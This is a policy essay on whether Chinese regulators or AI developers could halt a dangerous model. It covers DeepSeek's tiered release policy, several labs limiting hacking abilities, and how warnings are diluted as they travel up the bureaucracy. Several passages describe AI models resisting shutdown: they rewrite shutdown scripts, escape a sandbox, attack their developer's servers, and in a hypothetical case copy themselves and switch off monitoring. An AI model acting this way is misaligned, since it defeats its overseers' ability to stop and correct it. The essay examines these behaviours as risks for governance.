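Beijing was much tougher when an American company tried to buy a Chinese-founded one. Meta had agreed to pay about $2 billion for Manus, an agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, but in April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, dates the order to April 27. The Straits Times reported that China also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

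This was a real and expensive halt, imposed on a buyer outside China and a company that had left the country. A state that can undo a deal between a Californian buyer and a Singapore company should find it even easier to compel a developer in Hangzhou, where the founder, the engineers and most of the computers are within its reach.

However, the order stopped a change of ownership and left Manus free to keep selling its product. It also prevented Chinese-founded technology from coming under American ownership, so officials didn't have to choose between security and self-reliance. They would have to choose if an evaluator told them to halt DeepSeek.

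The case shows that the NDRC can act when the stakes are high. An evaluator who wanted to stop a transfer abroad might do better to convince the NDRC's planners than the trade officials at MOFCOM.

### What officials were trying to prevent

None of these measures was a public response to a test that had found a dangerous ability in a particular Chinese model. The 2023 wait and the 2026 campaign were largely about content and paperwork. The Manus order was about who would own a valuable company. The export proposal comes closest because it cites malicious software as a concern, but it covers whole categories of technology, and MOFCOM reportedly cleared two leading developers within a week of proposing it.

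The United States has gone further in this respect. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had to switch off its Fable and Mythos models for everyone to comply with Washington's June 2026 ban on foreign users, because it couldn't check nationality in real time. The ban was also an export control with a national security motive, but it took a leading developer's running models offline because of what they could do. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. China's export rules could work the same way if MOFCOM refused a license until a developer fixed a problem.

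The lack of a known case does not show that Beijing would never do this. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones, so officials may not yet have seen a domestic model that frightened them. They could also have acted in secret. The public knows about MOFCOM's summer meetings only because three people spoke to Reuters anonymously, and a quiet request to hold back one dangerous model would involve far fewer people than the meetings did.

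## What Chinese developers hold back on their own

If officials quietly asked a developer to delay a model, the developer could announce the delay as its own decision. Beijing seems to like this arrangement. Didi stopped registering new users "in order to cooperate" with a review, and the Shanghai exchange described the end of Ant's offering as the company's choice. But a developer may also hold a model back because its own staff are worried about it. Since August 2026, several Chinese companies have announced limits on their best models, and outsiders can't easily tell whether these limits came from official requests or the companies' own concerns.

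### The promises of December 2024

In December 2024, CAICT's industry alliance got 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), to sign AI safety commitments. The companies promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release, and be more open about what the models can do. Chinese models were getting close to the best American ones at the time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot already had reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1.

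The commitments set no level of danger at which a company would withhold a model or end a training run. Zhipu had already gone further in May 2024, when it signed separate international commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signers promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Both sets of commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them faces only embarrassment.

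### DeepSeek's tiers

DeepSeek came closer to a real threshold on December 3, 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its "systemic risk" policy. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of control. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek's definition of loss of control includes models that copy or improve themselves, so it partly covers Amodei's fourth danger, automated AI research.

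According to 智东西, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do in each area of danger, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. They also assign the model to one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones.

| Tier | The model's level in one area of risk | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
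|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and a red-line analysis showing a safety margin |

A red-line analysis estimates how close the model's remaining risk is to an intolerable level. DeepSeek refers to the red lines in the framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It grades each area separately, so a model that is mediocre overall could still be graded L3 for hacking.

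Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that run on its own servers, since the download doesn't include them. This is sensible because in Concordia AI's test, DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts more than three times as often without guardrails as with them. DeepSeek also approves online services and downloadable weights separately, so it could sell access to a model through its API while keeping the weights private. This would probably cost the company less than any other way of halting a release, because users who wanted the model would have to pay DeepSeek for it.

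An ethics committee of at least seven people makes the decision on L2 and L3 weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that its members come from management and teams such as safety, legal and product, and that it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them. But everyone on the committee works for a company that Liang Wenfeng controls, so a safety engineer would need courage to block a release Liang wanted.

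The state has also influenced what developers hold back. The ethics measures of April 2026 require companies to set up committees to review AI projects, and DeepSeek has given its committee a say in releases. An official who wanted to delay a model could call the committee's chair, and the company could then announce the delay under its own policy.

### What the policy leaves out

DeepSeek won't release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) lists alternatives the company could choose, such as suspending the release, switching to another version or removing the dangerous ability. None of these stops a training run, and removing an ability may well take more training. The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI does allow for suspending development once a model crosses a red line.

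American developers have recently held back more than DeepSeek has. 刘 notes that OpenAI said in November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

DeepSeek's release rules cover its online services and published weights, but not a model that its engineers use only to write code and run experiments. The Interim Measures have the same gap, so a dangerous private model at DeepSeek could fall outside both the state's main AI rules and the company's own release rules.

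The tiers also depend on what competitors have already released. Suppose Moonshot publishes a model that is very good at designing pathogens. A DeepSeek model that is almost as good would then be in L1 for biology, and DeepSeek could publish it after a standard assessment. This has some logic because a second such model adds little to what a terrorist can already download. DeepSeek also says it will record how much each release adds to the cumulative risk. Still, if every developer reasoned this way, the industry could pass any danger level in small steps, none of them big enough for a company to hold back a release. A fixed threshold, such as a model's success rate on a set of laboratory tasks, would stay the same regardless of what competitors released.

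DeepSeek V4 Pro would probably have been in L1 in every area, since Concordia AI found its dangerous abilities below those of the best open and closed models in each one. The committee wouldn't have needed to approve the release of its weights, even though the model sometimes interfered with its own shutdown. DeepSeek's testers could still have objected, because they look at what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

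Outsiders will have trouble checking any of this. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. Each new model card is supposed to list the risks that DeepSeek assessed, summarize the results and explain why it released the model. But the public may never hear about a model that DeepSeek held back.

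### Three limits on hacking

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 in August, before DeepSeek had published any tiers. The company said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on a test of building working attacks. By DeepSeek's standards, it would have been at least L2 for cyberattacks and possibly L3.

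During the two-week delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai strengthened its safeguards. This gives defenders a head start, and such a model is clearly useful to them. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Hugging Face used an earlier version, GLM-5.2, to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models after the leading American models refused to help.

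But many organizations take longer than two weeks to fix their software, and Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control what people do with the weights once they are public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

Z.ai had also built the dangerous skill on purpose. GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). That training included practice at finding vulnerabilities, which Z.ai could have left out if it had wanted a less dangerous model.

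Moonshot did something closer to this when it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability in October. Unlike a filter on Moonshot's servers, the reduction also applies to downloaded copies of the model. An attacker might restore some of the ability with more training, but that takes data, money and expertise.

MiniMax reported the most alarming findings. The company said in December that its 2.7-trillion-parameter model, M4, could break modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known breaks. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that M4 could also combine software flaws to escape from a sandbox, gain greater access to outside computers and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax left some abilities out of the public version and said it would provide them separately to a limited number of domestic research institutions.

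Some of these findings came while MiniMax was still training M4. The company could reasonably have paused then, but it reportedly responded by strengthening its own defenses. MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai all limited what the public could get and when, but none announced a halt to training or internal use. All three were worried about hacking. It's much harder to find a Chinese developer that has publicly delayed a model over biological weapons or because the model resisted shutdown.

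### Tests that nobody publishes

These announcements are unusual for an industry that has published very little about safety. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models and found published safety results for only 31 and no safety disclosure of any kind for 813, according to China Economic Review.

The total of 857 may make the developers look worse than they are. Nine companies can't have released that many flagship models in under six years, so the total must include many smaller versions, which matter less. The count also leaves out private tests, but an evaluator or a foreign government can't rely on a test it has never seen.

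In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The company didn't publish the results, and the newspaper's unnamed sources didn't say what the tests covered or when they took place, according to Chang and Hsiao in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. tech360.tv reports that DeepSeek did publish a paper that month warning that people could misuse open models and advising developers who build on them to add their own risk controls.

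Sarah Sun, who runs a nonprofit on AI governance in Singapore, gave Chang and Hsiao a plausible reason for the secrecy. She says American developers publish risk reports partly because the reports help them raise money, while in China admitting a risk can put off regulators and investors. If she is right, an evaluator with real power could make Chinese companies more secretive, since they would have even more to lose by writing down what their models can do.

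The silence hurt DeepSeek's reputation abroad. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave the company a failing grade in July, along with America's xAI and France's Mistral. DeepSeek then made fast progress, publishing an outside test and a risk policy within five months.

### Fear of the model or fear of Beijing

Developers might be holding back because they have started to fear what their models can do. This explanation fits MiniMax best, because a company whose own model can attack its servers has reason to worry without pressure from a regulator. It may also fit DeepSeek, which published its policy six weeks after it had reportedly received clearance to release models openly, so it had no obvious need to win that permission.

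The other explanation is that the companies are guessing what the state wants and doing it before being ordered to. Z.ai took part in the Commerce Ministry's summer talks, where the options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 about five weeks after Reuters revealed the talks. MiniMax's choice of only Chinese partners also fits this explanation. A company worried only about misuse would want trustworthy partners but would have no safety reason to require that they all be Chinese, although MiniMax may find domestic institutions easier to check.

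Beijing's signals are mixed, however. In July, Xi urged the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" and, in the same speech, warned about the pace of AI, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Trivium China says the government is trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models against security risks and control. A company that wanted to satisfy both aims might do roughly what Z.ai did and publish its weights after showing some caution.

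DeepSeek's four risks closely match the list in the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models, which suggests the company also had foreign regulators and customers in mind. As 智东西 notes, the policy appeared two days after OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would slow down, so DeepSeek may not have wanted to look careless by comparison.

It is almost impossible to tell whether developers limit hacking because they worry about the model or because they anticipate what the state wants, since Beijing fears the same thing. Both motives probably play a part. A danger that regulators rarely act on would be a better test. If DeepSeek delayed a popular model because the model kept rewriting shutdown scripts, and no official had asked for the delay, that would be good evidence of real concern. So would a pause in training or internal use, which brings a company little public credit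 and which officials might never notice. If the companies dropped their limits on hacking as soon as Beijing finished its export rules and stopped asking about the subject, that would suggest they had set those limits with Beijing in mind.

The difference matters most when the state wants a model released, because a company would then publish weights it had withheld out of fear of Beijing but might resist if it feared the model itself. 刘 doubts that developers will follow their own rules once safety conflicts with profit, and government pressure would be even harder to resist.

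For now, the state's public reaction is approving. The state-run Global Times carried Ma's report on the new limits, in which a Beijing professor praised them as "self-initiated" and responsible. Officials could go further and turn a company's rules into national ones. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that company policies with tests for dangerous abilities and planned responses fit well with the early stages of China's emergency system. DeepSeek helped write the national standard for filing, so its test without guardrails could plausibly end up in a later version. The CAC could then refuse a filing for breaking a rule that DeepSeek had written for itself.

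## Whether state control makes a halt easier or harder

Even if the CAC turned DeepSeek's release rules into a national standard, someone would still have to enforce it against DeepSeek. A state that reined in Jack Ma could probably stop a smaller company, but officials may not want to be responsible for stopping China's best-known AI developer.

### Why a halt might be easier

The optimistic argument has four premises:

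1. Courts and elections barely limit what the Chinese state can do to a company.
2. The state can also put pressure on a company in ways that don't depend on law.
3. Favored developers need the state too much to refuse it.
4. China's leaders are afraid of losing control of AI.

From these it concludes that a Chinese evaluator who finds a dangerous model can get it stopped.

The first premise is mostly true. In 2021 Beijing wrecked the private tutoring business, which was worth tens of billions of dollars, and the Carnegie Endowment found that the government did so with little hesitation. No tutoring company could hope to win in court, and neither could DeepSeek. Public opinion still matters somewhat. Protests against COVID lockdowns in late 2022 made economic recovery more urgent, which helped loosen the AI rules the following year.

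Xi can order a halt more easily than an American president can, but China's weak courts also let him cancel one just as easily, which is a drawback for safety. In a country with strong courts, a law requiring a halt above some threshold would bind the government too, and a safety group could sue if officials ignored it. No one could enforce such a law against Xi in court.

The second premise is also fairly well supported. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screen investors before they can meet DeepSeek's leaders and have told headhunters not to approach its staff. Carnegie adds that some employees have reportedly handed over their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets. Any company with at least three Party members is supposed to have a Party cell, which gives officials another channel into the company. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official who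 worked on China, told ChinaTalk that the Party now controls the AI sector partly by stopping companies from buying the computing power they want from abroad.

Most of these levers stop something from leaving China, however, and an engineer without a passport can still train a model. Officials also have little financial leverage over DeepSeek at the moment, because it has raised two big funding rounds. Liang Wenfeng himself put in a controlling share of the first, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). Officials could stop a training run by cutting off the data center, but only if they can reach it.

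On the third premise, a company's dependence on the state makes it more likely to obey orders but less likely to disclose dangers. DeepSeek wants approval for a stock market listing, a share of China's scarce chips and government customers, so it is unlikely to defy a direct order from Xi's office. But its own engineers know the most about its models, and a company that depends on its reputation as a national champion has a strong reason not to tell officials that those models are dangerous.

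Well-informed people disagree about how to read the leaders' fear. Gewirtz said the Party under Xi has "the most catastrophic worst-case scenario planning mentality" of any regime he could think of, which ought to make it receptive to warnings about AI. A September 2026 essay on six kinds of AI risk by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, seemed to support this view. But Lee points out that Chen began with threats to political security, such as a convincing fake video of a senior leader that sets off unrest. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology.

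Lee concludes that China is mainly debating control against speed, while Americans debate safety against speed. She asks which humans Xi means when he calls for "human control" of AI. Matt Sheehan, who joined Gewirtz on ChinaTalk, had heard contradictory accounts of how officials reacted to Anthropic's Mythos. Some of his contacts said the officials were badly shaken, and others said the officials saw it as another cybersecurity problem they already knew how to handle. So the danger the leaders fear may not be the one an evaluator has found.

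Even if all four premises are true, they show only that Xi could stop DeepSeek if he wanted to. None of them is about an evaluator, so the conclusion needs a fifth premise, that a warning from a testing institute would reach Xi in time and in a form that worried him.

Wuhan in early 2020 shows why that premise matters. In *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping*, Perry reviews a book on the outbreak by the political scientist Dali Yang. After the SARS epidemic, China had built an expensive national system for reporting infectious diseases. Nobody activated it when a new respiratory illness spread through Wuhan in December 2019, and the head of China's disease control agency found out from social media. The city's mayor was hoping for a promotion and had reason to silence the doctors who tried to warn the public.

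Once Xi gave the order, the state confined more than 10 million people in Wuhan to their homes for 76 days. Very few governments could have done that, but this power was no help until news of the outbreak reached the top leaders. An AI evaluator would be in roughly the same position as the doctors who first saw the disease, because its warning would also have to reach those leaders before the state used its power.

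### Why it might be harder

Like the doctors, most Chinese evaluators depend on people who want good news. CAICT belongs to a ministry that has to make the AI industry grow, and Zhejiang's officials look good when DeepSeek does well. Factory inspections give some idea of what this dependence can do to safety. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) compared listed Chinese industrial companies that had a former senior official in top management with those that didn't.

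In Fisman and Wang's study of Chinese companies, politically connected ones had 0.084 worker deaths a year per 1,000 employees, against 0.024 at the others, according to NBER's summary, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China* (2015). Fisman and Wang found no public report of a major safety audit at a connected company that hadn't just had a death, while about 4.6 percent of unconnected companies had an audit in years without deaths. After a death, inspectors audited both kinds of company at the same rate.

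Political connections seem to have kept inspectors away before the deaths but not to have protected firms afterwards. That pattern is worrying for AI because the purpose of testing an unreleased model is to act before it hurts anyone. The comparison is loose, since a factory that employs a retired vice mayor isn't a national champion. The study also can't prove that connections caused the deaths.

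The same study also covers the "no safety, no promotion" rules that Chinese provinces began adopting in 2005, which made officials' careers depend on meeting safety targets. The rules were associated with an 86 percent fall in death rates at connected companies and a 30 percent fall at others, nearly closing the gap between the two groups. Beijing could similarly judge MIIT's officials partly on AI safety. But while a province can count worker deaths every year, a catastrophic model might not appear once in an official's career, so he could meet his target without doing anything.

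Chinese officials can also suppress a finding with little risk of public exposure. If an American testing body shelved a report on a dangerous model, a journalist or a congressional committee might well uncover it. A Chinese evaluator could complain to other officials, or leak the report and risk prison. But an official who suppresses a true warning puts his own future at risk. The Party can't blame a disaster on a previous government of another party, so its leaders would look for lower-ranking officials to blame, and a memo with his name on it would be evidence against him. This should make officials reluctant to suppress a report, though it could also make them reluctant to commission one.

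The state's stake of roughly 5 percent in DeepSeek was worth about $4.6 billion after the second funding round. A long blackout across several provinces could easily cost more, so a government that cared only about money would protect the grid rather than its stake. But the state companies that hold the shares, which Yicai Global reports include China Telecom as well as China Mobile, aren't responsible for the grid.

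Yicai Global also names Boyu Capital, an early investor in Ant with links to Jiang Zemin's family. Boyu might bring DeepSeek powerful allies, but it might also make Xi mind less if the company suffered.

Chinese officials would probably object to a halt mainly because China could lose ground to the United States. An analyst quoted by The News International described AI as a "core sovereignty capability". How much ground China would lose depends on what is halted. If DeepSeek only has to keep a model's weights private, it can still use the model to build the next one. Gewirtz also argues that more capable models make the country that builds them more vulnerable. A lead is worth less if the models can break into the country's own power grid.

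Safety also matters commercially. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. A developer whose model caused a disaster would presumably lose more customers than one that launched three months late. These arguments are good ones for delaying a release, but much weaker for a long halt to training.

### Fragmented authoritarianism

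Ministries that disagree about this can delay each other. Political scientists call the pattern "fragmented authoritarianism", a term from a 1988 study by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg. Voters in China cannot remove the Party, but many organizations share the power to make and carry out its policies. As the Japan Forum on International Relations explains, a leader with a new policy has to win over other ministries and lower levels of government, because each of them controls something the policy needs. Policies therefore move forward through bargaining, usually in small steps, and often change along the way.

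If the CAC wanted to hold back a DeepSeek model, MIIT could object that the industry would suffer, the NDRC could bring up the five-year plan, and Zhejiang could ask for time to look into it. None of them would have to win the argument. If DeepSeek planned to publish the weights in ten days, they would only have to prolong the discussion until then.

Scholars disagree about whether the theory still fits China under Xi, who has tried hard to make it obsolete. Perry calls Xi's goal "fused authoritarianism", in which a disciplined party follows a single leader. Xi chairs many of the central commissions that are supposed to resolve disputes between agencies. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation* argues that the theory no longer describes Chinese foreign policy.

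The evidence from domestic policy is more mixed. The Japan Forum on International Relations looked at "military-civil fusion", Xi's program to link defense and civilian industry. In 2017 Xi created and chaired a commission to run the program, but the NDRC, the military and the agency that supervises state-owned companies still seemed to have different goals. Dali Yang gave up the theory twenty years ago because he thought Chinese government had improved, but returned to it to explain what happened in Wuhan. Xi complained during the pandemic that officials might do nothing unless he sent instructions.

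These accounts are compatible if the fragmentation is mostly confined to matters Xi isn't following. The ministries comply when he is watching, but an evaluator's report would start far below him in the hierarchy.

Fragmentation can even help an evaluator by giving it more institutions to appeal to. Lee puts the Ministry of State Security and the CAC on the side of control, and the NDRC and MIIT on the side of speed, though she says the camps blur in practice. The Ministry of State Security isn't responsible for making the AI industry grow, and it becomes more important whenever AI looks dangerous. If MIIT held back an evaluator's report, the security ministry might take it to the leadership just to show what MIIT had missed. The armed forces are a less promising option, because Lee finds little sign in their public doctrine that anyone there wants restraint.

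### How a warning shrinks on its way up

Officials can also weaken a warning without openly opposing it. In *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) studied how this works using a large set of leaked emails from the propaganda department of a prefecture, the level of government below a province, in south central China. The department wrote reports on complaints that were making people angry online, sending some to the province and keeping others to itself. Pan and Chen found 643 of these reports, covering 3,423 complaints from 2012 to 2014, and compared those the department sent with those it kept.

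The department was more likely to pass on complaints about matters like pollution or the quality of schools than complaints that accused the prefecture's own government of embezzlement, graft or violence. It also shielded counties below it, but only those with ties to the prefecture's leaders through a shared workplace or birthplace. The province was less likely to hear about wrongdoing in those counties.

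The department mostly did this by leaving things out, without censoring or falsifying anything, which makes it hard for superiors to punish. Most of the complaints stayed on public websites, so the province could have found them. Pan and Chen suggest that a superior might not look very hard, partly because he can plead ignorance and blame the level below if a scandal breaks.

DeepSeek is somewhat like a well-connected county. An official in Hangzhou could send Beijing an accurate report on the company's content filters and its progress with Huawei chips, but omit the paragraph about shutdown scripts. Officials sometimes lie outright, too. Pan and Chen cite research on the Great Leap Forward famine, which found that more ambitious provincial leaders were more likely to falsify farm procurement figures, and that more people died as a result.

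The Party knows it has this problem. *Bypass the Lying Mouths* (2016) finds that the Party has learned to go around lower officials and collect raw data directly, which has improved its knowledge of what local governments are doing. The method works better for some kinds of data than for others. With AI, the closest equivalent would be for a Party commission to have the model retested by people who don't answer to MIIT or Zhejiang. If the model isn't public, the commission would need to know there was something to test and get access from the developer.

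How much the softening matters depends on the stakes. In an example with invented numbers, an evaluator thinks a new model has a 10 percent chance of causing a grave accident, which would cost China RMB 1 trillion. Six months of extra safety work would remove the danger, but the delay would cost RMB 40 billion. The report passes through three layers of officials, and each layer halves the risk estimate.

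| Who has the figure | Chance of an accident | Expected loss (chance × cost) | Is a RMB 40 billion delay worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 10% | RMB 100 billion | Yes |
| After the first layer | 5% | RMB 50 billion | Yes, narrowly |
| After the second layer | 2.5% | RMB 25 billion | No |
| Leaders, after the third layer | 1.25% | RMB 12.5 billion | No |

The delay is worth its cost if the chance of an accident is above 4 percent (RMB 40 billion divided by RMB 1 trillion). The evaluator's estimate is well above that, but the leaders' is well below it. The estimate could fall this far without anyone rejecting the report, as long as each official along the way decided that the people below him were a little too worried.

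The leaders might still halt the model if they feared a bigger accident. At a 1.25 percent chance of an accident, the delay becomes worthwhile once the accident would cost more than RMB 3.2 trillion, and leaders with the mentality that Gewirtz describes might well imagine one that large. They could also multiply every warning by eight to undo the softening. But then an honest estimate of 10 percent that reached them unsoftened would become 80 percent, and they would soon halt harmless models.

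Pan and Chen's findings suggest a different version, in which officials don't change the number but sometimes withhold the report. If each of the three layers passes it on half the time, the leaders have a one in eight chance of seeing it. When they do see it, the figure is still 10 percent, and they order the halt. Extra routes to the top are very valuable in this version. With three separate routes, each as unreliable as the first, the chance that at least one copy gets through rises to about 33 percent. Real routes wouldn't be fully independent, since the same official might know about all three, but the better odds are a good reason for an evaluator to send its report to more than one agency.

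### One finding in three situations

If DeepSeek hires an outside evaluator for its next model, as it did for V4 Pro, and the evaluator finds something alarming before the release, what happens next depends heavily on the kind of danger.

| | Threat to China's own infrastructure | Loss of control during training | Either one, with an American rival ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows | The evaluator and DeepSeek, then the security agencies | A few DeepSeek engineers | The same people |
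| Who decides | The CAC and the security agencies, or Xi for a long halt | Liang, unless the news gets out | Xi, for anything costly |
| What can be stopped | Release and transfer abroad | The training run | Release; training only briefly |

**A threat to infrastructure.** In the first case, the evaluator finds that the model can break into the software that controls Chinese power grids. This news would probably travel fast, and hardly anyone passing it on would gain by understating the danger. The finding comes with a list of real flaws that grid operators have to fix, and DeepSeek would remember that MIIT had punished Alibaba Cloud over a flaw it was slow to report. According to Asia Society, the police ministry has a bureau that regulates the security of company networks. Both that ministry and the Ministry of State Security would want to know at once. Through the CAC, the news could reach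 Cai Qi, who also has a position on the Party's national security commission.

The CAC could delay the filing on its own, and a phone call from any of these agencies would probably keep the weights off the internet for a few weeks. A longer halt might need Xi's approval, because MIIT and the investors would have time to object. But training and internal use would probably continue, since the security agencies would want the model's hacking skills. The state would most likely get the model without it being released to the public. That would make Chinese power stations safer, but it might not make other countries safer.

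In the second case, loss of control, the model is still in training when it copies itself to another server and switches off the software that monitors it. Only a few engineers would know. An evaluator with only API access, which is all Concordia AI had to V4 Pro, wouldn't see this. Chinese standards let developers commission outside assessments, but The Straits Times notes that China hasn't proposed independent monitors inside AI companies of the kind Anthropic wants.

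So Liang would decide first, and he could stop the run in minutes. He would lose little from a short pause, because developers save copies of a model as they train it and can restart from the last good one. He might stop for a weekend, change something and carry on without any official hearing about it.

An engineer might tell the evaluator anyway. The evaluator would then have to work out whom to tell, and the law is unclear on this for a model that isn't public. Asia Society describes this as a familiar pattern in which an issue touches so many priorities that many institutions can claim it and none clearly owns it. Officials are also most likely to soften the report at this stage, because each one who handles it can honestly add that DeepSeek says it has fixed the problem.

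The evaluator's best hope would be to appeal directly to Xi. Andrew Yao has signed international statements on red lines for AI, and Xi has praised him publicly, so a letter from him might reach Xi. If it convinced him, the state could order DeepSeek to stop the run. It could also order the data center to cut the power, if the data center was in China. Neither step would affect the copy on the other server if it had already left the company.

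The third case, in which an American rival is ahead, is the most realistic because American companies do lead. If the model's danger is to infrastructure, rivalry makes a halt to release more likely, because publishing the weights would give American agencies a tool for attacking Chinese grids. But it makes a halt to training less likely, because China would want a model as good as the American ones for defense.

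If the danger is loss of control, rivalry with the United States may be enough to prevent a halt. In the invented example, if the American lead tripled the cost of a six-month delay to RMB 120 billion, the delay would be worthwhile only if the chance of an accident were above 12 percent. The leaders would refuse it even if the evaluator's 10 percent estimate reached them unaltered, so better reporting wouldn't help.

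Honest reporting might matter again if the pause were shorter. If the cost is spread evenly over time, a one-month pause costs RMB 20 billion and is worthwhile at any risk above 2 percent, as long as a month is enough to fix the model. The leaders would accept that pause at a risk of 10 percent but not at 1.25 percent, so their decision would depend on which figure was reported.

China would also lose less by halting if the United States paused at the same time. Washington would want to know why it should stop, and the obvious way for Beijing to explain is the channel for AI incidents that Xi and Trump agreed on in September 2026. But Xi would have to approve the message, and he would be telling his main rival that China's most famous AI company had lost control of its model.
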